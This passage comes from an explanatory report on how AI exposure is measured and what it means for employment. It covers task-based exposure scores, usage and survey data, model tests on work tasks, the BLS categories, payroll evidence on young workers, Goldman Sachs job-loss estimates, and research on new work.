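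The task scores then add up to an occupation's score, weighted by estimated working time. Here is the calculation for the letting assistant, with invented usage figures and the labels and minutes from before:

| Task | 2023 label | Automated share of use | Score | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write to tenants | E1 | 40% | 0.70 | 60 |
| Look up records | E2 | Too few queries | 0 | 60 |
| Show flats | E0 | Not counted | 0 | 300 |
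| Translate notices | E1 | 80% | 0.90 | 20 |
| Copy details from forms | E2 | Too few queries | 0 | 40 |

The result is (60 × 0.70 + 20 × 0.90) ÷ 480, or about 0.13. The theoretical score β, weighted by the same minutes, was 0.27. Real scores are also low on average, at 0.08 across occupations, with a maximum of 0.73.

A task gets at least half of the maximum score once people use Claude for it often enough, even if all of that use is augmentation. The filter is a bigger problem for testing the 2023 scores, because a task that the rubric labels E0 would score 0 even if thousands of people used Claude for it. The measure can therefore identify exposed tasks that people don't yet use AI for, but not tasks that the rubric wrongly ruled out.

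Microsoft's measure is based on conversations with its assistant Copilot rather than on the rubric. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) matched these conversations to O\*NET's intermediate work activities, a list of 332 activities that different occupations share. Its "AI applicability score" combines which activities people use Copilot for with how successfully and how broadly Copilot handles them. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, an activity counts only if the model helped with or performed at least a moderate part of it. An activity that people often bring to Copilot therefore adds little to an occupation's score if Copilot usually fails at it.

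Using activities shared across occupations reduces the need to guess the user's job. However, an activity then gets the same score in every occupation, no matter how differently people do it. The score also does not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them.

The highest scores went to computer and mathematical work, office and administrative support, and jobs such as sales that involve providing information. This mostly agrees with the exposure scores, though people who have conversations about clerical work aren't necessarily clerks.

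### Asking workers what they use AI for

Surveys can show who the user is and include people who don't use AI. Bick and colleagues surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Workers named their occupation and saw its ten most important O\*NET activities. They then marked which ones they do (4.7 on average) and which ones they regularly use generative AI for.

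By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In the pooled data, the share was below half in about 60% of occupations and above 70% in about one in six. Rates were lower for individual tasks. Only about 3% of tasks were above 50%, and the highest rate was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Workers in the same occupation use AI for different parts of the job, so an occupation can have a high rate even if there is no single task that nearly all of them use it for.

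Bick and colleagues then checked how well exposure scores predict these rates. Each percentage in this table is the share of the variation in use that a score explains.

| Exposure score | Between occupations | Between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| α, no credit for extra software | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| β, half credit | 40% | 34% |
| ζ, full credit | 50% | 44% |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans, based on abilities | 53% | |

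ζ, the version of the 2023 scores that looked most speculative at the time, does best. This makes sense, since chatbots can now do much of what required additional software then. The oldest score in the comparison, a 2018 measure of suitability for machine learning, explains less than 1% of the differences between occupations.

Even the best scores leave about half of the variation unexplained, and some predictions are far off. This table compares actual use with the rate ζ predicts.

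| Occupation | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Data entry keyers | 56% | 27% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

The most surprising figures may be partly noise. The analysis includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and at that size a rate of 61% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. The largest gaps in a long list are also more likely to be flukes. But the estimates for clerical jobs are off in the same direction so consistently that chance is unlikely to explain it.

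Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers may have fewer technical skills and less reason to experiment, and that rules may stop them from putting confidential data into chatbots. The occupations that use AI more than predicted tend to give workers more freedom. Special education teachers, for instance, work face to face but also plan lessons, and they can often decide how to plan them.

The survey may also measure automation poorly, because it covers only people who have a job and records whether they use AI in it. If a phone system answers the calls that a receptionist used to take, the remaining receptionists may never use an AI tool, and the survey leaves out any receptionist who lost the job. Bick and colleagues also describe their figures as a lower bound, because workers may not notice AI inside other software. High exposure and low reported use could mean that AI has hardly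 reached clerical work or that employers are using it without the clerks, and the survey alone can't show which.

Exposure scores are much worse at predicting what an individual will do. A worker's occupation explains about 18% of the variation in who uses AI at work, and ζ explains only 8%. The task explains about 11% of the variation in whether a particular worker uses AI for it. Adding a separate effect for each person raises this to 44%, so some people use AI for many of their tasks while others doing the same tasks use it for few or none. Age, sex, race and education account for very little of the difference between people.

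Part of the explanation may be that people learn to use AI on one task and then try it on others. Current users who were already using AI six months earlier use it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation, but that could be because enthusiasts started first. Bick and colleagues also found that workers are more likely to use AI for a given task if their other tasks are ones for which other people commonly use it, which enthusiasm alone doesn't explain as easily. If people do learn this way, use within occupations will keep growing even without better models.

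These adoption rates matter for the productivity forecasts, since a tool that nobody uses saves no time. In Bick and colleagues' simple framework, the gain from each task is

share of all work × share of workers who use AI for it × productivity gain for those who do.

Suppose a task makes up 2% of all work and AI makes its users 25% more productive at that task. Output for the whole economy rises by 0.3% if 60% of workers use AI for the task, and by 0.1% if 20% do.

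### Testing models on work tasks

Tests can include tasks that are missing from usage data because hardly anyone has given them to a model. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, ran the broadest such test so far. They used GPT-4 to select O\*NET tasks for which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and turned 6,648 of them into 12,078 concrete assignments. Each assignment went to five of 41 models. People with experience of the work then gave more than 60,000 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9, of how a manager would judge the results.

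| Rating | Meaning | Share of responses at or above this level |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | Useful after editing | |
| 7 | Just good enough to use without edits | 60% |
| 8 | As good as an average worker's | 50% |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's | 27% |

Mertens and colleagues treat a rating of 7 or more as a sign that a model could automate the task, and a rating of 4–6 as augmentation. They base the distinction on the quality of the work, whereas the Forum bases it on the kind of task.

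The results give only weak support to the idea that routine work is the easiest to automate. Models produced usable work in 64% of cases for office and administrative tasks, 56% for both management and computer and mathematical tasks, and 50% for legal tasks. The order is roughly what the Forum would expect, but the differences are small. Community and social service, which the Forum put in its lowest class, scored 62%. The highest score, 69%, was for installation, maintenance and repair. But the test included only tasks with a substantial text component, and mechanics may spend little time on those, so the score doesn't show that they are the easiest workers to replace.

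A success rate of 60% also doesn't mean that a company could hand over 60% of the work, because somebody has to find the failures. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, and checking a model's attempt takes ten minutes. If the person redoes the 40% of attempts that fail, the average time is 10 + 0.4 × 60, or 34 minutes. This is a large saving, but the person still checks every attempt, so the model is augmenting the work, not automating it. At a success rate of 95%, the average falls to 13 minutes, ten of them spent checking, and an employer might consider dropping the checks.

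The title refers to two ways automation might spread. In a crashing wave, models go quickly from failing at long tasks to succeeding at them, and affected workers get little warning. In a rising tide, models improve at short and long tasks together. METR's tests of software and research tasks looked more like a crashing wave. At the METR slope that Mertens and colleagues quote, a success rate of 60% would fall to about 34% on tasks ten times as long. In their own data, it falls only to about 53%.

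For tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the success rate of leading models rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, success rates will reach 88–97% for most of the tested tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues regard this as a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. Progress may be even faster, however, since the newest models they tested are from 2025 and AI has since begun to speed up AI research.

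The test leaves out much of what makes office work difficult. Each assignment contained all the information the model needed, so no model had to find the right file, use the employer's software or ask a colleague what a client meant. The models answered in at most 700 words. If the test included the letting assistant's task of looking up an answer in the agency's records, the prompt would already contain the records, which would remove most of the task. An agent with access to office software could do some of this searching, but the test doesn't show how well.

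The raters also judged a model's work against their idea of an average worker, not against actual human work. GDPval, a 2025 test by Patwardhan and colleagues, compares models' work with people's work on the same assignments. It covers 44 occupations, far fewer than the test by Mertens and colleagues.

### The Bureau of Labor Statistics' exposure categories

In August 2026 the BLS combined five of these measures into a single classification of 831 occupations. Three are theoretical: the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, the 2023 scores by Eloundou and colleagues, and a similar set of scores by Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues. The other two, from Anthropic and Microsoft, measure observed usage.

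Because the five use different scales, the BLS first converted each score into a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a lower score. It then took the median rank of the theoretical measures and the median rank of the usage measures, which for two numbers is their average. For an invented occupation, the calculation looks like this:

| | Percentile ranks | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical measures | 0.30, 0.70, 0.74 | 0.70 |
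| Usage measures | 0.40, 0.80 | 0.60 |

A clustering algorithm then grouped occupations with similar pairs of medians into low, moderate, high and very high exposure categories. According to TechInformed, 206 occupations are in the top category, about a quarter of the total. The BLS estimated 211 of the 4,155 ranks because some measures don't cover every occupation.

Combining five measures makes the result less dependent on the quirks of any one of them, but the five aren't independent. Eisfeldt and colleagues applied the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues with a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Anthropic's measure uses the rubric's ratings as a filter, so three of the five rely on the same rubric. The median of the three theoretical measures also always lies between the two based on that rubric. When those two agree, as 0.70 and 0.74 do in the example, the third can barely change the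 median.

Percentile ranks also discard the level of exposure. If models became twice as useful in every occupation, the ranks and categories would stay the same. An occupation rated "very high" is more exposed than most others, but a "low" rating doesn't mean an occupation is safe. The theoretical measures assume AI no more capable than that of mid-2023, so the categories may miss occupations that have moved up the ranking since then.

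The BLS warns that the categories don't distinguish automation from augmentation or predict employment, wages or productivity. For example, customer service representatives and web developers are both in the top category, but the BLS expects the number of customer service representatives to fall by 5% by 2035 and the number of web developers to grow.

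## From tasks to employment

If a model can do 25% of the work in an occupation, employment in it might fall by 25%, stay the same or grow. This depends on how much more customers buy when the product gets cheaper, and on whether the remaining tasks still make up a job. Exposure scores measure neither, so the share of tasks a model can automate is not an estimate of the share of jobs that will be lost.

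### When cheaper work creates more work

In the simplest case, labour is a firm's only cost and competition forces the firm to pass on all its savings. Suppose translating a contract takes four hours at $25 an hour, so an agency charges $100. If a model saves a quarter of the labour, the translation takes three hours and the price falls to $75. The agency needs fewer hours per contract, but more people may want contracts translated at the lower price.

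Let s be the share of labour saved per unit and e the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. When e is 1, a 1% fall in price raises sales by about 1%. If price, sales and employment all start at 1, the new values are

price = 1 − s,

sales = (1 − s)^(−e),

employment = labour per unit × sales = (1 − s) × (1 − s)^(−e) = (1 − s)^(1−e).

| e | Sales if s = 0.25 | Employment if s = 0.25 | Employment if s = 0.9 |
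|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 1.33 | 10 |

Saving a quarter of the labour can therefore cut employment by 13%, leave it unchanged or raise it by a third. The last column is relevant to a suggestion by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed in the economist Joshua Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. In this simple case, sales would have to grow tenfold to keep everyone employed. That's conceivable for software but not for leases, since cheaper paperwork wouldn't lead people to rent ten times as many flats.

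The simple case also makes two assumptions that favour employment: labour is the firm's only cost, and the firm passes all its savings on to customers. If labour is only half of the firm's costs, saving a quarter of it lowers the price by 12.5%. When e is 2, employment is then 0.98 times its original level instead of 1.33 times, and e has to exceed about 2.15 before employment grows. If the firm keeps the savings as profit, the price doesn't change and employment falls by 25%.

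The value of e can also change over time. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2017) uses two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars to show that automation first increased employment in these industries and later reduced it. Bessen's VoxEU column, *Automation and jobs*, uses cloth to explain why. In the early 19th century the average adult had one set of clothing, so people bought much more cloth when machines made it cheaper. By the mid-20th century most people had full closets, and further price cuts no longer raised sales enough to make up for the labour saved.

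Forecasters would need to know where each exposed service is on this path. For the invented letting agency, cheaper letters won't create more tenants, so e for the assistant's writing is probably close to zero. But many companies put up with bad software because better software costs too much.

### When tasks depend on one another

The calculation also assumes that a firm can remove a quarter of the work without affecting the rest. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, consider jobs where this isn't true because the quality of the whole is the product of the qualities of the tasks, so doing one task badly lowers the value of the others. For example, a brilliant legal argument is worth little if the lawyer files it late.

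In a simplified example with invented numbers, a worker splits eight hours between two tasks. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the day's work is the product of the two qualities. Four hours on each task gives 4 × 4 = 16. If a machine takes over one task at quality 4, the worker can spend all eight hours on the other, and the value doubles to 4 × 8 = 32, even though the machine now does half of the tasks. The worker also becomes harder to replace, because a second machine would have to reach quality 8 rather than 4 to do the remaining task equally well.

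Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices will overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way, because the indices add up tasks as if they were independent. Workers' incomes can even rise, as long as they are still needed for some essential task.

But the example only works if extra time keeps improving the result and someone will pay for the improvement. A negotiator with twice as long to prepare may get a much better deal, but a clerk given twice as long to copy a form will copy it no more accurately, so the employer will want half as many clerks. Gans likewise expects the remaining tasks to become more valuable in professional services, medicine and management, and expects clerical workers to be displaced more directly.

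The effect on employment also depends on whether a firm can separate a job's tasks. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job as two tasks, where AI can either assist with one of them or do it alone while a person does the other. If the bundle is weak, meaning that the firm can separate the tasks at little cost, AI takes over a task and the job gets narrower. Employment then falls if demand for the output responds too little to the lower price. If the bundle is strong, AI improves the work but the person stays. The letting assistant's translations are easy to split off, because someone else can translate a notice. Writing up a repayment plan is harder to split off from negotiating it, because the person who talked to the tenant knows what both sides meant.

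In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) shows that strong task bundles can preserve a senior job while eliminating the junior job that used to include the automated task. For example, a law firm may still need a partner to advise clients, but not the trainee who summarised documents for the partner.

The order of the steps in a job matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI tends to carry out runs of neighbouring steps, and is used less in jobs where the exposed steps are scattered. Suppose a process has eight steps of ten minutes each and AI can do four of them, so that the exposure score is 50% whatever their order. Each handover to the AI takes eight minutes of instructions and checking. The worker saves 32 minutes if the four steps are next to each other, because one handover is enough, but only 8 minutes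 if they alternate with human steps, because each then needs its own handover.

Even a correct forecast of employment would not be enough to predict wages. Gans gives an example, based on work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, in which software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping. The remaining work is solving problems and handling exceptions, which fewer people are qualified to do, so wages can rise while employment falls. If software instead takes over the most expert part of a job, more people can do the rest, so employment can rise while wages fall.

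### Offsetting effects within firms

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, tested some of these ideas on data from 2010 to 2023. They used online résumés to identify which companies employed people to build AI applications and what the applications did. They then compared descriptions of the applications with O\*NET's tasks, assuming that an application replaces labour in the tasks it resembles. From this they calculated each occupation's average exposure in each firm and how unevenly that exposure was spread over the occupation's tasks.

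Firms that adopt AI tend to be large and successful already, so simply comparing them with other firms would be misleading. Hampole and colleagues therefore predicted each firm's AI adoption from the growth of AI staff at the other companies it usually hires from. If United Health often recruits from Target, for example, and Target hires many AI specialists, some of them will probably end up at United Health whether or not it has a special need for AI.

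A one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure reduced an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14%. An equally large increase in how unevenly exposure was spread across tasks, with the average unchanged, raised the share by about 8%, because workers could shift their time to tasks that AI didn't affect. This supports the ILO's idea in 2023 that task scores that vary widely are a sign of augmentation.

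Hampole and colleagues found that within a firm, employment in the mostly well-paid occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 3.5% relative to the least exposed. But firms that adopted AI grew faster, and when the researchers included that growth, the most exposed occupations slightly increased their share of total employment. Food preparation lost share, even though AI can do little of it, because restaurants and canteens rarely adopt AI and so grew more slowly.

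A firm can grow by taking customers from its competitors, so this growth doesn't necessarily mean more jobs overall. The data also mostly predate generative AI. The applications of the 2010s typically did one task, such as filing expense reports, and left workers plenty of others. A language model that can help with most of an office job may leave them fewer.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

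The best-known evidence on generative AI comes from the records of ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. In the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) followed millions of workers up to September 2025 and used the scores of Eloundou and colleagues to measure how exposed each occupation was. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to the least exposed, while employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady. The 16% estimate controls for anything that affects all of a firm's workers equally, such as a bad year for sales.

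They also sorted occupations by how people use Claude for the tasks involved. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people used Claude mostly to automate tasks, and grew in those where the use was most strongly augmentative.

The August 2026 revision, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), extends the data to June 2026 and has a new headline figure of 19%. It isn't directly comparable with the 16%, because it comes from a plain comparison without a regression:

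| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths of occupations | 100 | 89 |
| Three least exposed fifths | 100 | 110 |

At 89 rather than 110, employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace. The gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by 4 points in about a year. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates with firm controls have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis. The 16% estimate is therefore less secure than it looked in 2025.

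The gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Young workers already in those occupations were no more likely than before to leave or lose their jobs. Across all ages, there is no sign of mass displacement. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. Base pay hardly differed by exposure, though the data exclude bonuses and shares.

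Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated automation from augmentation by including both in one regression, along with overall use of Claude. One standard deviation more automation was associated with about 10% lower employment among 22- to 25-year-olds. The difference was about 4% for ages 26–30 and close to zero for workers over 40. Augmentation showed no clear link to employment for the young, but was associated with about 2% higher employment for ages 41–49. Newer Claude data give much the same results for automation, while the evidence that augmentation helps is mixed.

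This is the best evidence so far that the distinction between automation and augmentation matters for employment. The link is a little surprising, since Anthropic's labels only describe delegation within a conversation.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for this, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from 18 points to 9. The smaller figure is the better estimate if something else hurt graduates at the same time, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI harms graduates because it is good at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

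The sample also isn't typical of the country, since it contains few small firms and a large share of exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and the margin of error for the survey's estimate includes zero. The two sources agree for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs grew faster in the survey. Some young people may also have found work at small firms that the payroll sample misses. The 19% is therefore probably too high for the country as a whole, though not obviously too high for office work in large companies.

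### Did the decline start before ChatGPT?

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found that the decline started before language models came into wide use, which is evidence against language models having caused it.

Researchers measured unemployment risk by dividing the number of people claiming unemployment insurance by the number employed, for each of 22 broad occupational groups in each state, from 2015 to October 2025. Workers in exposed groups, such as computing, normally have a much lower risk than workers in groups such as construction. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release in November, and had disappeared in some later quarters. After the release, the risk in exposed groups levelled off, though one would expect it to keep rising.

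The loss of this advantage closely tracked interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began to raise in March 2022. When Frank and colleagues leave interest rates out of their model, exposed occupations seem to do much worse after ChatGPT's release. When they let exposed occupations respond to interest rates differently from other occupations, the ChatGPT effect becomes statistically insignificant and explains almost nothing.

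However, unemployment claims are a poor measure of what the payroll study found. People who have never had a job usually can't claim, so a fall in graduate hiring would hardly appear in the data. Frank and colleagues recognise this and also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and the gap again opened before ChatGPT. This evidence challenges the payroll study more strongly than the claims data do, because it covers much the same people.

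They also used course syllabi to measure how much graduates had studied subjects that language models can handle. After ChatGPT's release, graduates who had studied more of these subjects found work sooner, and earned more in their first job if it was highly exposed. This is evidence against the idea that employers no longer want such knowledge, though the explanation may be that good students choose these courses.

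Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that the trends differed before ChatGPT, but they have several replies. One is that if the later decline had only reversed a temporary pandemic boom, it should have stopped at the old level. During the pandemic, employment of young workers grew about 13 points faster in exposed jobs than in the least exposed ones. It has since fallen by about 30 points relative to the least exposed jobs. The first 13 points of that fall undid the pandemic gain by late 2022, and the other 17 took exposed jobs well below their relative position in 2018–2019.

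The gap also kept widening after interest rates peaked and began to fall. Occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI, and controlling for this sensitivity barely changes the payroll estimate (17.8 points instead of 17.9). But the sensitivity measure comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected technology and finance.

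Remote work is another possible explanation, because managers may be reluctant to hire beginners they can't train in person. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job postings, and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and employment. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis on payroll data and found that the link persists.

Both sides could be partly right. Language models can't explain a decline that began in early 2022, and employers probably didn't stop hiring in anticipation of them. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities became more convinced that it could automate office work but didn't change their hiring plans. Yet higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom don't easily explain why the gap for young workers kept growing into 2026. The LinkedIn data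 on job starts end in December 2024, before agents could do much office work, so they can't rule out a larger effect since then.

### Job openings

If language models mainly replace office work, employers should advertise fewer office jobs, and in-person jobs should make up a larger share of openings. The evidence for this is patchy. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) cites recent research that finds openings have fallen in occupations and firms where AI can substitute for workers, and risen where it is more likely to augment them. Frank and colleagues cite other studies that find no decline in openings in exposed occupations or in places that adopt AI most. These results may be compatible, because a study that doesn't separate automation from augmentation would miss losses and gains that cancel out.

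Rising openings in augmentable jobs would be consistent with a move towards in-person work, since measures of augmentation such as the IMF's complementarity index count face-to-face contact. But they also count long training and responsibility, so the growth could just as easily come from lawyers as from site managers. The payroll study provides more direct evidence of a shift. Young people's employment grew by about 10% in the less exposed occupations, the least exposed of which are largely in manual labour, cleaning and healthcare. This growth didn't fully offset losses elsewhere, so total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2%.

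The content of job openings also changes. Hampole and colleagues found that when a firm's AI applications resemble a task, its later advertisements for the same occupation put less weight on the skills for that task, by 4.5% for each standard deviation of exposure. A count of openings would not measure this change, and it may include jobs that nobody intends to fill, because generative AI makes advertisements easy to write.

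### Goldman Sachs's estimates of jobs lost

In April 2026 Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had reduced American payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. The payroll figure is the net of about 25,000 jobs a month lost to substitution and about 9,000 added by augmentation (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month*).

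The bank's economists estimated these job losses rather than counting them. They combined exposure scores with the IMF's complementarity index to rate occupations for substitution and augmentation, then used a regression to infer how each rating affected employment. The estimate could include the effects of anything else that affected the same occupations at the same time, such as the interest rates in Frank and colleagues' study. The bank thinks the true loss is probably smaller, because its method doesn't fully count hiring for data centres or the extra demand from higher productivity.

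By June the monthly estimate had fallen to about 11,000. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy*, attributes the improvement to data-centre construction. But the article also describes the 11,000 as losses in "AI-affected industries", which seems to exclude construction. If construction explains the change, AI wasn't necessarily replacing fewer office workers in June than in April.

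The bank's long-term forecast has moved in the other direction:

| Date | Forecast for the United States |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | AI displaces 6–7% of workers, with a range of 3–14% |
| June 2026 | About 9%, or 15 million workers over a decade |
| October 2026 | Up to 9%, while slower hiring lowers employment by another 3% |

Goldman Sachs assumed a productivity gain of 15% in both August 2025 and October 2026, so a larger expected gain doesn't explain the increase. In June its economist Joseph Briggs described the 9% as workers who would be "reallocated to new positions", but in October he described them as workers who would be displaced. Someone who loses a job and finds another fits both descriptions, so the forecast doesn't imply 9% unemployment.

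Fifteen million workers over ten years would be about 125,000 a month, five times the 25,000 that the bank attributed to substitution in April. The figures measure somewhat different things, since the first counts people who lose a job and the second estimates how many more jobs would otherwise exist. Still, the bank expects most of the disruption to come later.

Briggs expects job losses from AI to come in recessions. Lichtenberg reports that the share of Americans in routine jobs has stayed level during expansions and dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, without recovering afterwards. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for every percentage point that the national unemployment rate rose. If AI follows this pattern, stable employment in a healthy economy is weak evidence of what firms will do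 in the next downturn. AI may not follow it, because a firm can subscribe to a language model at any time without first buying machinery. But firms would still have a reason to wait for a downturn, since dismissing people in good times is unpleasant whatever replaces them.

Workers who lose their jobs may have a harder time than the totals suggest. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, they take about five weeks longer to find work, and those aged 35 and over are affected most. This doesn't contradict the payroll study, because older workers can be less likely to be harmed overall and still suffer more when they are dismissed.

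### The latest figures

The wave of AI layoffs that many people expected in 2026 hasn't arrived. In *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, published in November, Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs expects another year of few hires and few layoffs.

By October, Goldman had counted 208,000 layoffs announced since May 2023 that companies attributed to AI, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). This count is unreliable because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, which sounds better than admitting they hired too many people. It also leaves out jobs that companies stopped filling, and the payroll study finds that most of the adjustment happens this way.

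The number of announced job cuts attributed to AI varies widely from month to month. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 in May 2026, about 40% of all cuts that month, but only 1,265 in October, the lowest number of the year. AI's abilities didn't decline in those five months, so the figures must partly reflect a few large announcements and what companies thought investors wanted to hear.

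By late 2026, 25% of American workplaces used AI, and 28.2% expected to use it within six months. Outside manufacturing, industries with higher adoption have had weaker employment growth, and Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs considers the relationship statistically significant. The bank sees the clearest losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Unemployment among young technology workers has also risen above the rate for all technology workers.

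Total American payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, although forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lowered its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000, or 39,000 a month. That monthly correction is more than three times the 11,000 jobs a month that Goldman Sachs attributed to AI in June, so an effect of that size would be too small to detect in the national total.

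## New kinds of jobs

Estimates of automatable work start from a list of the tasks people do today, so they can include the tasks that AI takes over but not the ones people will start doing later. A list made in 1940 could not have included defending computers against hackers, which cybersecurity analysts now do. Similarly, suppose applicants to a letting agency start using AI to forge payslips, and an assistant there spends half an hour a day checking for this. A score based on the old list would cover the letters that a model now writes for the assistant, but not the payslip checks.

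Goldman Sachs's figure of 25% is therefore a share of existing work and leaves out "new work", the economists' term for tasks and job titles that didn't exist before. New work has been common in the past, which is one of the main reasons to doubt that automation will leave people without jobs.

### Displacement and reinstatement

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, separate several effects of technology on labour. When machines take over tasks, they displace workers and lower labour's share of national income. Automation also raises productivity, which increases demand for labour in the tasks that people still do. When new tasks appear that people do better than machines, labour's share rises again, which they call the reinstatement effect.

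In a simplified version of their model, all tasks matter equally, new tasks replace obsolete ones, and labour's share of income equals the share of tasks that people do. The numbers here are invented.

| | Tasks people do | Total output | Paid to labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60% | 100 | 60 |
| After automation | 50% | 110 | 55 |
| After automation and new tasks | 55% | 110 | 60.5 |

Automation raises output in this economy, but total pay falls until new tasks appear. If automation had raised output to 125, labour would have received 62.5 even without new tasks. Workers therefore do worst when a technology replaces many people but saves little money.

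New work has not always kept pace with automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred from US industry data that employment growth slowed in the three decades before their study because automation displaced workers faster, new tasks added less demand for labor, and productivity grew more slowly.

### Finding new jobs in census records

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) measured new work more directly, by comparing successive editions of the Census Bureau's index of about 35,000 job titles to find new ones. Americans describe their jobs to the Bureau in their own words, and its staff look up each answer in the index. If they keep seeing a title that doesn't fit, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The researchers excluded mere rewordings, such as "software applications developer" when the index already had "software developer".

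A job can exist long before it enters the index. Orville and Wilbur Wright called themselves bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and aeroplane inventors in 1910, but "airplane designer" didn't enter the index until the 1950 edition.

Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles added to the census index since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production work. A title is much narrower than an occupation, so the estimate doesn't mean that 60% of workers are in occupations that didn't exist in 1940, as people often repeat. For example, "sommelier" entered the index in 2010, but restaurants already employed sommeliers, who had been counted as servers.

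The 60% is also probably too high. The public data don't show how many people hold each title, so the researchers assumed that an occupation's workers are spread evenly over its titles. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, the method assigns 5% of its workers to new work. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), the same economists checked this assumption against confidential survey answers from 2011 to 2023. They found that 18.3% of workers held jobs introduced since 1970, whereas the older method gives about one in three. The true share may be somewhat higher, because they deliberately counted only answers that closely matched a new title.

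New work can also grow without adding jobs. If 100 typists become word-processor operators, employment in new work grows by 100, but total employment doesn't change. The Census Bureau rarely removes old titles from its index of job titles, so comparing editions can't show how many kinds of work disappeared.

### Which inventions led to new work

To find out where new job titles come from, the 2024 study compared the text of American patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with descriptions of occupations. It classed a patent as automating an occupation if the text resembled the tasks workers do, and as augmenting it if the text resembled the occupation's job titles, which describe what the occupation provides. For example, it linked a 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat to laundry workers as automation, and a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails to nail technicians as augmentation.

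The patent method and studies of language models define augmentation differently. Under the patent method, an augmenting invention gives an occupation something new or better to offer. Software that helps a secretary draft letters faster resembles the secretary's tasks, so this method would probably class it as automation.

A 10% increase in an occupation's augmenting patents predicted about 2% more new job titles over a decade. Automating patents made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for augmenting ones. The two kinds are hard to separate because they tend to affect the same occupations (the correlation has been 0.74 since 1980).

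They also had opposite effects on employment. To get closer to cause and effect, Autor and colleagues used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier to predict the later ones. This table shows how 10% more patents of each kind changed an occupation's employment over a decade.

| | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmenting patents | +0.5% | +0.3% |
| Automating patents | −0.3%, not clearly different from zero | −0.5% |

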